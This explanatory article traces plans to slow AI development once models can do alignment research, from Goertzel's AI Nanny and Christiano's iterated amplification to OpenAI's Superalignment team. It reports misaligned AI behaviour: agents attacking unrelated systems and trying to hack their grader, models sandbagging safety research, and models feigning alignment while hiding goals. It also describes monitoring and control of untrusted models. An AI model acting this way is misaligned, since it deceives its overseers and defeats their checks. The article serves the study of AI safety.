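# Plans to slow AI development only once models can do alignment research: origins and evolution

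## What the plan proposes and the ideas it rests on

A late slowdown is a proposal for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to keep building more capable systems until those systems can do useful research on making AI safe, and only then to slow down. They would use the extra time and these systems to make the next generation safe before building it. Most people who favour this, like those who want AI development to stop today, fear that humans could lose control of very capable AI, with human extinction as one possible result. The two groups disagree about when extra time does the most good.

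The idea predates the current models. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace listed it among the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI. They thought it would be better to get close to dangerous AI first, then stop and do the safety work. By 2026, planning to use AI for safety work had become ordinary company policy. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, said in a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI systems to play a growing part in keeping later systems safe. Whether to slow down while they do this work is much less settled.

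The central task is alignment research, the work of finding out how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives an example of misalignment in a swarm of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Without being asked, the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack into the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm with the same tendencies would do.

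That worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. In a 2023 debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, one suggested threshold was the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, but developers passed that long ago.

### From full speed to a slowdown and back

Versions of the plan differ a good deal, but the common core runs like this:

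1. Developers build more capable models at full speed or close to it.
2. They, or people watching them, look out for the trigger, meaning the capability or event that should start the slowdown.
3. Once it arrives, developers slow or stop further gains in capability.
4. They move AI labour from building stronger models to alignment research and other protective work.
5. They resume when they have good evidence that the next step is safe, and slow down again when that evidence runs out.

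For Cotra, the trigger is the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows very fast because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. This process is called recursive self-improvement. A model might, for instance, write and test the code that trains its successor, which then does the same job better. In Cotra's illustration, the AI progress you expected over the next ten years, or even thirty, arrives in a year or two. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive such growth. The software loop probably comes first, since automating chip factories and their supply chains is a much bigger job. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, so how to recognise the trigger is now a near-term question.

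The point of danger may be hard to recognise. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, give poor warning because researchers write a harder set each time models reach the top of the last one, and no particular score marks that point. Cotra would like companies to publish other measures, such as the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. She thinks the best indicator is whether a company is making discoveries faster than before, but admits that this signal would come very late.

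Slowing down at that point need not mean stopping. Cotra says that by default nearly all AI labour would go into making AI more capable, while in a full stop none would, and there is a wide range in between. If the default were one year from automated AI research to vastly superhuman systems, she would want to stretch it to ten or twenty, with capabilities increasing in small steps. She prefers this to a ten-year pause followed by a jump.

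One problem with a pause is overhang, where unused computing power or ideas pile up and allow sudden progress when the pause ends. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a six-month pause during which chips keep improving. When it ends, companies rush straight to models they would otherwise have reached gradually, and they lose the chance to find faults in the weaker models in between. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also argues that pauses do not maximise the time available at the critical levels of capability. It proposes adjustable limits on computing power for AI research and a tax on deployment based on a model's capabilities. By 2026, intentional slowing had come to be called "pacing", as the economics blog Noahpinion explains.

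Cotra's list of work for the AI systems in the meantime starts with alignment, followed by finding and patching security holes before attackers do, and defence against engineered diseases. Nobody would know for certain whether these AI researchers were aligned. A model that wanted power would have a motive to do alignment research badly, and Cotra points out that the same is true of biodefence. She proposes assuming from the outset that the models' loyalty is uncertain, and relying on monitoring, restrictions and inspection of their inner workings. If people check everything, they lose much of the speed, but if they check less, they may give the models the power to take over.

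Cotra is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early systems under such controls. She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't make the switch. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put only 100 of them on safety, because its competitors are close behind and it never committed to a number.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, warns in a 2026 essay against imagining a single pause in which researchers solve the problem and after which the race resumes as before. He would apply restraint again at each new level of capability. Developers would need to know in advance what standard they have to meet, and regulators would need room to adjust it if, for example, a project outside the agreement were catching up.

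### The trouble with "human-level"

People often shorten the trigger to "once AI reaches human level", but that phrase is close to useless without more detail. Cotra, for example, describes being on a conference panel in New York where the moderator defined "artificial general intelligence" as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it would probably exist by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists said yes. Shortly afterwards, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them on this, they backed away from the definition, and some suggested that such AI more or less existed already.

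Cotra prefers the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's far more demanding standard, under which AI must beat the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. Such AI could arrive years after AI that meets the milder standard the panellists seem to have had in mind.

Even a strict definition leaves a problem, because AI abilities are uneven. Training works best where success is quick to check, as with code that either runs or doesn't. A model may therefore surpass the best programmers while remaining poor at moral philosophy or policy design. The plan would suffer most if systems became superb at AI research and almost nothing else, because the intelligence explosion would begin before any models were competent enough at safety research to be redirected to it. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and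 that safety researchers she knows already get large speed-ups from AI. But a usable trigger has to specify the work, how well the AI must do it, and with how much human help.

### Why wait at all?

Supporters give four reasons for waiting. They fit together less neatly than they first appear to.

One reason to delay a slowdown is that later models are better researchers. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, as Carlsmith puts it, so if alignment is hard, a slowdown that relied on them alone would have to be very long. Large numbers of expert-level AI systems could do much more each month. This reasoning favours starting the slowdown when AI can do useful alignment research, whether or not it is dangerous yet.

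Later models are also more useful to study. Amodei says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls the models of 2026 a "gold mine". Amodei's company was building frontier models throughout those years, so he had other reasons to dislike a pause. If this is the reason for waiting, the slowdown should begin when models first show the faults that researchers want to understand, which can happen long before a model can run a research project.

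Carlsmith expects the political will for restraint to grow as direct evidence of danger accumulates and as AI affects more of people's lives. On this reasoning, the trigger for slowing down is whatever convinces governments and the public, perhaps an accident or an alarming test result. That could come early, from an accident with a weak model, or too late, since a dangerous system may arrive without a convincing warning first.

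Finally, supporters treat delay as scarce. Lead time is how far a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, and it limits how long the leader can slow down before being overtaken. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can pause for just under two years and stay ahead. Any lead it uses up earlier won't be available then. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, similarly describes having "limited chips to spend on pausing", though he calls his view tentative and supports efforts to bring a pause closer. The amount of delay available may not be fixed, since an early pause might lead to institutions that make a later one possible. Saving the lead until just before AI becomes dangerous also requires someone to forecast when that will be.

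People who support a late slowdown can disagree about when it should start, depending on why they want to wait. Suppose that models begin to deceive their users in 2027, automate most AI research in 2028 and become good at alignment research only in 2029. Someone who wants better models to study would slow down in 2027. Someone who wants to save lead time for the point just before the greatest danger would probably choose 2028. Someone who wants capable AI alignment researchers would wait until 2029, when an intelligence explosion would already be under way.

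### The rivals, and how hard each thinks alignment is

A late slowdown makes most sense if alignment is too hard to solve at full speed but easy enough that AI systems nobody fully trusts can make real progress in the time available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that the odds of disaster are not fixed but depend on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models. The plan also needs a gap between the point where AI transforms safety research and the point where it becomes uncontrollable. Cotra says this gap must be at least six months to a year, even without a slowdown. If the jump to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, took days or weeks, probably nobody would notice the trigger for slowing down until it was too late.

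Those who would pause now generally think alignment is harder than the plan assumes. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI help on the research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

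Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even more pessimistic. According to Carlsmith, they doubt that humans can solve alignment at their present level of intelligence, and would use a pause to create more intelligent humans who could. Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade, and doubts that a ban would last that long.

People at the other end would not pause at all. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose took developers' success at making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Critics replied that a model might say agreeable things to people with power over it while having different goals, in which case good behaviour would be weak evidence of alignment. Opponents of a pause can also think alignment is hard but expect a pause to make things worse, by creating an overhang or by putting less careful developers in the lead. They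 do have to believe that the extra time would not reduce the danger enough to make up for those harms.

### What every version has to settle

AI can be used to align its successors without a slowdown. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, from the 2010s, is a method in which copies of a trusted system work together to train a more capable successor, and it does not address the pace of AI development. Plans for a late slowdown do, and they raise the questions of what should trigger the slowdown, how long it should last, what the time is for and who should slow down. The same questions apply to the delays that AI companies began in 2026.

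Rivals limit how long the leader can pause, and they can gain ground even if they can't buy more chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped. Progress might well slow during a pause, when there is less computing power for experiments, or speed up if AI does the research.

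If AI systems are to do the alignment research, the rules must let developers keep running capable models on a lot of computing power throughout the slowdown. A complete shutdown would prevent the research that the delay is meant to allow. Inspectors also have to distinguish safety research from capability research. Cotra doubts that regulators currently have the technical depth to check compliance with, for example, a rule that half of all computing power go to safety.

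A single developer can slow down alone, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as its lead allows, which may not be long in a close race. Companies within one country could slow down together under regulation, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about that. He thinks slowing down across countries is harder. Before the United States could resume, an international body would have to examine the US safety evidence. That evidence may contain the country's most valuable technical secrets, and some of the examiners might be working for China.

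## Before 2020: limited AIs that buy time and AIs that align their successors

Long before any model could help with alignment research, people who worried about superintelligence had ideas about how to use a moderately capable AI. Some wanted an AI just strong enough to hold back more dangerous ones while people decided what to do next. Paul Christiano wanted to use each AI to help train a slightly more capable successor, and hoped this would work well enough to make slowing down unnecessary. Plans for a late slowdown combine parts of both ideas.

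### An AI that holds the others back

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined his version, an "AI Nanny" perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its designers would make it strongly reluctant to change its goals or raise its intelligence quickly. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, but would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

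People would use those years to work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the runaway technological change that many futurists expected once machines became much smarter than humans. Goertzel saw no practical way to halt technology by agreement. He thought that if the United States stopped work on AI, China and Russia would most likely treat this as an opportunity. He also thought that small groups were gaining the means to do increasing damage, and that governments were too slow to keep watch. He didn't want a permanent ban, though his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

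The plan depends on the nanny being much easier to build safely than the superintelligence it is meant to delay. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Goertzel thought the really hard part was keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically rewrote itself, and a nanny would not rewrite itself. But he conceded that nobody could specify its goals precisely. He would tell it to stay open to the possibility that it had misread them, and he accepted that it might misread that instruction too. Because the nanny would control the world's robots, such a mistake could be very hard to undo, even if its intelligence were modest.

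Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the pace of AI development more generally. The reading guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises his concern that if several projects are close to building AI and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning the race. *Superintelligence 27* explains that Bostrom thought the leader in brain emulation (running copies of human brains on computers) might get far enough ahead to develop AI with little disturbance from others. He also saw a downside to delay for people alive now, who risk dying before they can benefit from superintelligence. In a 2026 paper, he returned to that trade-off and estimated when to slow down and for how long.

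The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, reached its own two-stage plan by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. In a fundraising and strategy post, MIRI (2017) argued that people should not rush to settle humanity's long-term direction. They would need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. Before that period could begin, somebody would have to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, when any group that learns to build very capable AI might destroy the world with it.

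MIRI proposed ending that period with a "minimal aligned" AI, which would have only the abilities it needed for the job. MIRI wanted as much work on alignment as possible and no more capability than necessary, though some readers took the name to mean an AI that was only just aligned. The AI's developers would give it a limited task that stopped others from building dangerous AI, which people in the field came to call a pivotal act. They would leave the larger questions about humanity's future for later.

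Goertzel and MIRI thus wanted an AI to create the pause and people to do most of the thinking during it. The trigger, in effect, was the ability to build the limited system. Neither plan required rival developers to agree, which is a large part of their appeal but also makes them alarming, since one group would impose its decision on everyone else. MIRI did not get far with the technical work. In a later account of its strategy, it said it no longer had enough hope in the research it had started in 2017 to make that its main effort.

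### Early promises to be careful later

Meanwhile, companies began to promise to change course as artificial general intelligence (AGI) got close. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

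Unlike many later promises, the clause has a trigger. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI did not say who would make that forecast or judge whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, though it would itself lose most by stepping aside.

The clause also does less to slow AI than it may seem to. It would remove one competitor, which could give the leading project more time, but it would also give that project OpenAI's help, and it would not oblige the leader to spend the extra time on safety. If OpenAI were ahead, the clause would not apply. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it believed safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Eight years later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's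 principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He left out the promise to assist a rival, but expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further".

Demis Hassabis, who runs what is now Google DeepMind, described something closer to a late slowdown. People often cite his remarks as an early example, though they come from the 15 March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*. When the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point, Hassabis replied, "Potentially." He thought that as AI neared a "gray zone" before AGI, the best course might be to stop pushing performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, perhaps even proving their limits mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to join in, "Avengers assembled", and had already told the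 mathematician Terence Tao that this was more pressing than problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

Hassabis gave examples of signs that the gray zone had arrived, such as an AI that produced a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a problem of its own that it wanted to solve. Commenters on a transcript of the episode asked how he could be sure these signs would come before AGI, and early enough to leave time for the proofs. One asked why the work shouldn't start now if there was so much of it and it was so important. Another doubted that Google would let DeepMind stop once a lot of money was at stake. Hassabis also didn't make clear whether he meant DeepMind alone or every developer.

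His pause would have used human mathematicians. The idea of getting AI systems to do the work has a different source.

### Training a model on a team of its own copies

Christiano worked at OpenAI in 2018, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls it, as the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) notes. His scheme, iterated amplification, starts from a problem with training AI, which is that developers need a person or program to judge a model's answers in order to improve them. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check whether a picture shows a cat. But nobody can readily check whether an economic policy is wise, and waiting several years to see how the economy does is far too slow for training.

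*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some of these tasks as "beyond human scale". Developers could train a model on something easier to measure instead, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a capable model might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Much alignment research poses the same difficulty, because people would have to judge proposals for controlling systems more capable than themselves.

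Christiano's answer was to let the person doing the judging use the model as an assistant. One cycle goes as follows:

1. A human, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer alone.
2. H splits it into easier subquestions and gives each one to a separate copy of the current model, X.
3. H puts the copies' answers together into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to produce that final answer directly, without H or the other copies.
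5. H starts again on harder questions, with the improved X as the assistant.

In symbols, with a subscript for the round:

Xₙ₊₁ = Train(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

Amplify(H, Xₙ) is a team of H and several copies of Xₙ. Train(…) produces a new model that imitates the team. The starting model, X₀, answers at random, so H effectively works alone in the first round.

Suppose H asks ten subquestions every time, and each new model imitates its team perfectly. X₁ then answers as well as one person would. X₂ answers as well as a person with ten such assistants, which makes 11 people. X₃ matches 111 people and X₅ matches 11,111, although H never consulted more than ten copies at once. Real models imitate imperfectly, but this exponential growth is the reason for repeating the cycle. Each new model learns only to give the same answers as its team, so it may find a quicker route to them than the team's.

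Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel instead of in separate rounds, so the model was always being trained to match a team that kept improving. They also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H was not needed for every example. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also inspects the model from time to time during training.

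### A small example

In one example, a ball moves between five cups numbered 1 to 5. It goes from cup 1 to 3, from 3 to 5, from 5 to 2, from 2 to 4, and from 4 back to 1. H can look up any single move, but has time for only two questions per problem. The aim is a model that can predict where the ball will be after many moves.

In the first round, someone asks H where a ball that starts in cup 1 will be after two moves. X₀ can't help, so H looks up the moves and finds that the ball goes from cup 1 to cup 3, then to cup 5. H does the same for other starting cups and other rules, and the developers train a model on the results. This model, X₁, can answer two-move questions in a single step.

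In the second round, the question is where the ball will be after four moves. H can't look up four moves with two questions, so H asks one copy of X₁ where a ball from cup 1 will be after two moves (5), and another copy where a ball from cup 5 will be after two more (4). H answers 4, which matches the full path of 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. After training on many answers like this, X₂ can handle four moves in a single step. The next round reaches eight moves and the sixth reaches 64, with H asking just two questions each time.

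### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, including a larger version of this puzzle. They replaced the human with a short program that split up the questions, and counted how often they had to call it during training.

| Task | Question for the model | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many moves under a fixed rule? | Do half the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
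| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Find the values of the variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
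| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks in the ordinary way, by giving them the correct answers. Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks without being given the correct answers to the hard questions. They learned at worst modestly more slowly and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. If a human expert had to supply the examples, amplification would require much less of the expert's work.

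This was good evidence that the training process could be stable. Before the experiments, it was quite possible that a model learning from copies of itself would make no progress. But the tasks came with a perfect way to split them up, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can do the same with messy real problems. The experiments also did not test alignment in any strong sense, because a model that tracks balls as they move between cups has little opportunity to deceive anyone.

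For real problems, they relied on argument. To compare two designs for a city's public transport, H could ask different copies about construction costs, reliability, and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly, and then decide how to weigh these factors. Splitting the work would not have to be efficient, because even if ten copies together did only 10% better than one, the team would still have something to teach the next model. Companies and universities show that groups can do better than individuals, and the copies would have no office politics. This is plausible for transport planning but much less obvious for research that depends on a new idea.

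### A chain of handovers

Christiano was content to proceed in steps because of how he defined success. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports that he aimed to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it, rather than to ensure that all future intelligences would be aligned. That generation would then face the same problem with its own successors.

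Under this standard, people need to align systems a little more capable than their existing overseers, and those systems then help to align the next ones. This doesn't require a theory of alignment that covers every possible superintelligence. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano treated many later dangers as problems for "the civilization that we become", which AI systems would largely run. If those systems look after human interests, they can deal with such dangers themselves, and will have done a great deal of thinking by the time they face them.

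The handovers may have to happen quickly. Christiano told Filan his best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance it would take only a month. Several handovers would have to fit into that period, and people could check only the first few closely.

Later plans for AI to do alignment research use the same reasoning, including Jan Leike's "alignment MVP", an AI just aligned and capable enough to speed up work on its successors. With this approach, human researchers don't have to solve everything in advance, but the early handovers become very important, because if one goes wrong, a misaligned system will be helping to oversee all the systems that follow.

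### Do the errors add up?

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique, which MIRI published as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* with Christiano's answers inserted. Christiano said the difficulties were all legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but he disagreed about how hard they were to overcome.

Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. He pictured a huge bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass notes to one another, and never see the overall plan. If the bureaucracy somehow invented an advanced mathematical method that none of its members understood, their good intentions couldn't guide its use, because they couldn't tell whether it was being used for good or ill. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular pressures in how people build and train systems,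 so he would start with weak systems free of those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that if the combined system began pursuing some other goal, "we're back to square one".

Yudkowsky also asked how quickly safety would be lost as imitation became less exact. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. He would also be fairly comfortable with a copy known to differ only in being slightly less intelligent. But if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from a human, it might differ in any way that people can't detect. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else.

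Even honest mistakes can build up over many rounds. Suppose that in the cups example, X₁ gets 99% of two-move questions right and every later model imitates its team perfectly. A 64-move answer depends on 32 two-move answers, so a model would get only about 72% of 64-move questions right. If X₁ were 95% accurate instead, that figure would fall below 20%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than its copies were on the easier questions it asked them.

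Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives several answers to this. Teams can put the same question to many copies of a model that is right 80% of the time and get a much more reliable answer than one copy would give. This works less well if the copies all make the same mistake, which is likely because they are identical. Training also continues after imitation. The team rewards the new model for behaviour the team approves of and questions it about its reasoning. It also investigates a random sample of the model's actions very thoroughly, with severe penalties for any deception it finds, which Zhu compares to a tax audit. The team should be able to keep up with each new model, because the model is more capable than one copy of the old model but less capable than the whole team.

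Christiano's deeper hope was what he called corrigibility. A corrigible AI is very cautious about whether it is really helping, and asks when it is unsure. Christiano thought this was simple enough for a model to learn, and that a somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more so. Errors would then tend to shrink from one generation to the next. If that is right, the comparison with the cups is misleading, because cups cannot notice that an answer is wrong. But Zhu acknowledges that this was an intuition, and that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if it proved false.

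### Is the first system already too dangerous?

Yudkowsky's other main objection bears more directly on a late slowdown. He argued that to imitate a person well, a model needs that person's abilities as well as its own, just as you would need a pocket calculator's abilities to pass for one. An AI that could convincingly imitate people doing difficult research might therefore be smarter than any of them. Developers would need a very powerful AI that they had no way to trust before they could begin the process meant to produce a trustworthy one. Simpler dangerous systems would be possible earlier, so there could be a period when people could build AI that might kill everyone but not yet AI that could help.

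Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his plan did not depend on it. His early models could be much less capable than people and make many mistakes, as long as those mistakes did not come from a system pursuing a hidden aim. To ensure this, he was counting on progress on two unsolved problems. The first was how to give a more capable overseer enough insight into a weaker model's thinking to spot harmful side effects, and the second was how developers could find the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either problem was impossible to solve, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

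This dispute is about whether people can break hard thinking into pieces that weak, safe systems can manage. The 2018 experiments could not settle it because they began with tasks that can be broken down this way. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then trying them. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's alignment scheme would not work as it stood, but still urged donors to give him as much money as he could use.

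If Yudkowsky was right about the order in which abilities arrive, a slowdown that waits until AI can do useful alignment research would start after AI had already become dangerous. Christiano's reply makes the plan more workable, but it also suggests starting the slowdown at a much lower level of ability than the expert-level research described in many later plans, because his first assistants would be useful while still well below human level.

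### Competitive, so that nobody has to slow down

In a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano argued that nobody knew how to build AI that was both as effective as possible and reliably beneficial. Developers would have to choose between the two, and competition would push them towards effectiveness. Either they would have to agree to resist that pressure, or researchers would have to remove the need to choose. He put most of his effort into the second approach, and was not working towards a late slowdown. Zhu accordingly describes the agenda's goal as AI assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives" and only try to help the people who use them.

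Christiano thought competition was almost the whole problem. "You can't take it slow because other people aren't taking it slow," he told 80,000 Hours. Even without rivals, many people would still rush to use AI because they wanted to be richer next year, but he guessed that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large. He also doubted that the leading developer would have much of a lead it could use to be cautious. He thought it more likely that there would already be many other AI systems almost as good as its own.

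This is why Christiano was so strict about efficiency. Yudkowsky had worried that checking untrusted models against one another might make the scheme a million times slower to run than ordinary AI. He said he could become interested in a version about 20 times slower. Christiano thought that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". He was talking about the system's efficiency, not about delaying AI development, but the two are connected because if safe AI needs ten times as much computing power, either its developers fall behind or everyone else has to hold back.

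This mattered less for MIRI, because its limited AI only had to do one job before anyone else built something dangerous. According to Bergal's summary, Christiano considered that goal less ambitious than his own, which required systems that could keep up with unaligned ones indefinitely.

Slowing down together was the fallback if the technical work failed. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that people's behaviour, including whether they could reach agreements, would probably affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance, but he thought behaviour was harder to change. He said that increasing the amount of safety research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", while an equally large change in people's behaviour would be "a kind of epic project".

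Zhu's account includes a kind of slowdown, but it comes after the technical success. Two countries are racing to build AGI, and neither is willing to limit the power of its systems. Because both have used Christiano's methods, the systems stay under human control and help their operators negotiate a treaty. In the stable period that follows, researchers solve the remaining foundational problems before anyone builds an AI that can improve itself without limit. Until the treaty, neither country has had to slow down or trust the other. If aligned AI were much less competitive, they would have to reach an agreement before they had such systems to help them, while each still had a reason to keep going.

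## 2022–2024: OpenAI plans an automated alignment researcher

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed having AI systems do alignment research. His goal was to build the simplest system good enough to help align its successors. He called this an alignment MVP, after the software industry's term "minimum viable product".

Leike did not want to rely on people finding a complete solution by themselves, because one might exist but be too hard for them to find. An MVP could be much less than that. It could work without internet access, and its output could leave out some of its knowledge, as long as some of that output was useful. Alignment researchers also had more promising projects than people to work on them, and AI would let them turn computing power, and therefore money, into research.

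The plan depends on people recognising good research. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. If that holds generally, a model whose ideas are mostly bad can still help, because it can produce a million ideas and people can keep the best. He added that if people can't judge alignment proposals even with AI assistance, nobody will adopt good proposals from humans either.

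That is a fair point, but it is less comforting if most of the ideas are bad. Suppose one in a thousand of the million ideas is good, and reviewers approve every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. They would approve 1,000 good ideas and nearly 10,000 bad ones. Human researchers propose far fewer ideas and discard many weak ones before anyone else sees them.

One of the main risks Leike saw was that a system that was nearly an MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because most experimental alignment work resembles ordinary machine-learning research. He expected AI to automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case building an MVP would not change the overall pace. Someone who wanted a late slowdown would have started it at about the point when a system was nearly an MVP, but Leike didn't propose a slowdown.

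### OpenAI adopts the idea

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made the MVP company strategy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published that August. They described three stages of work:

1. Train models with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
2. Train models to help people judge answers that are too difficult to judge alone. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments for them.
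3. Train models to do alignment research, with people spending more and more of their time reviewing it.

OpenAI thought that an alignment method that worked for AI of any capability was probably very hard to find, and aimed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so OpenAI expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose system.

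They acknowledged that this could fail. AI assistants might amplify small biases in the people or models they learned from. More seriously, they wrote, the least capable models that could help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case OpenAI would not get much help from its own systems. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about Christiano's scheme, and OpenAI's plan had no fallback for it.

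Critics noted that the plan left a lot to OpenAI's judgement. The company would have to decide how far to push capabilities to get a useful assistant, and when to slow down. It would make those decisions while it had a powerful research tool that was also useful for building products.

### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and had no way to steer it or prevent it from "going rogue". The team was to solve the main technical problems in four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far.

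The team's first goal was "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to then run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The plan for aligning this first researcher had three parts.

The first part of the plan was a way to train the automated researcher on work that people struggle to judge. OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight) and to study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody checks. Leike explained one way to measure progress in a podcast interview for AXRP, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Researchers take a good answer and plant a subtle flaw in it. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to critique the flawed version. If the first copy detects the flaw much more often than the second mentions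 it, the critiques are leaving out problems the model can detect.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that people might, without noticing, train a model to write critiques that merely sound good, then rely on those critiques to train the next model. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things to work out. He wanted to deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether the method caught it.

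The second part, validation, meant looking for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's inner workings. Leike stressed that developers should not train the model to pass these tests, because it might learn only to look aligned, and the tests would no longer provide independent evidence. His team had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual units in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to. The explanations were mostly poor, but a program could produce and score them for every unit in the model.

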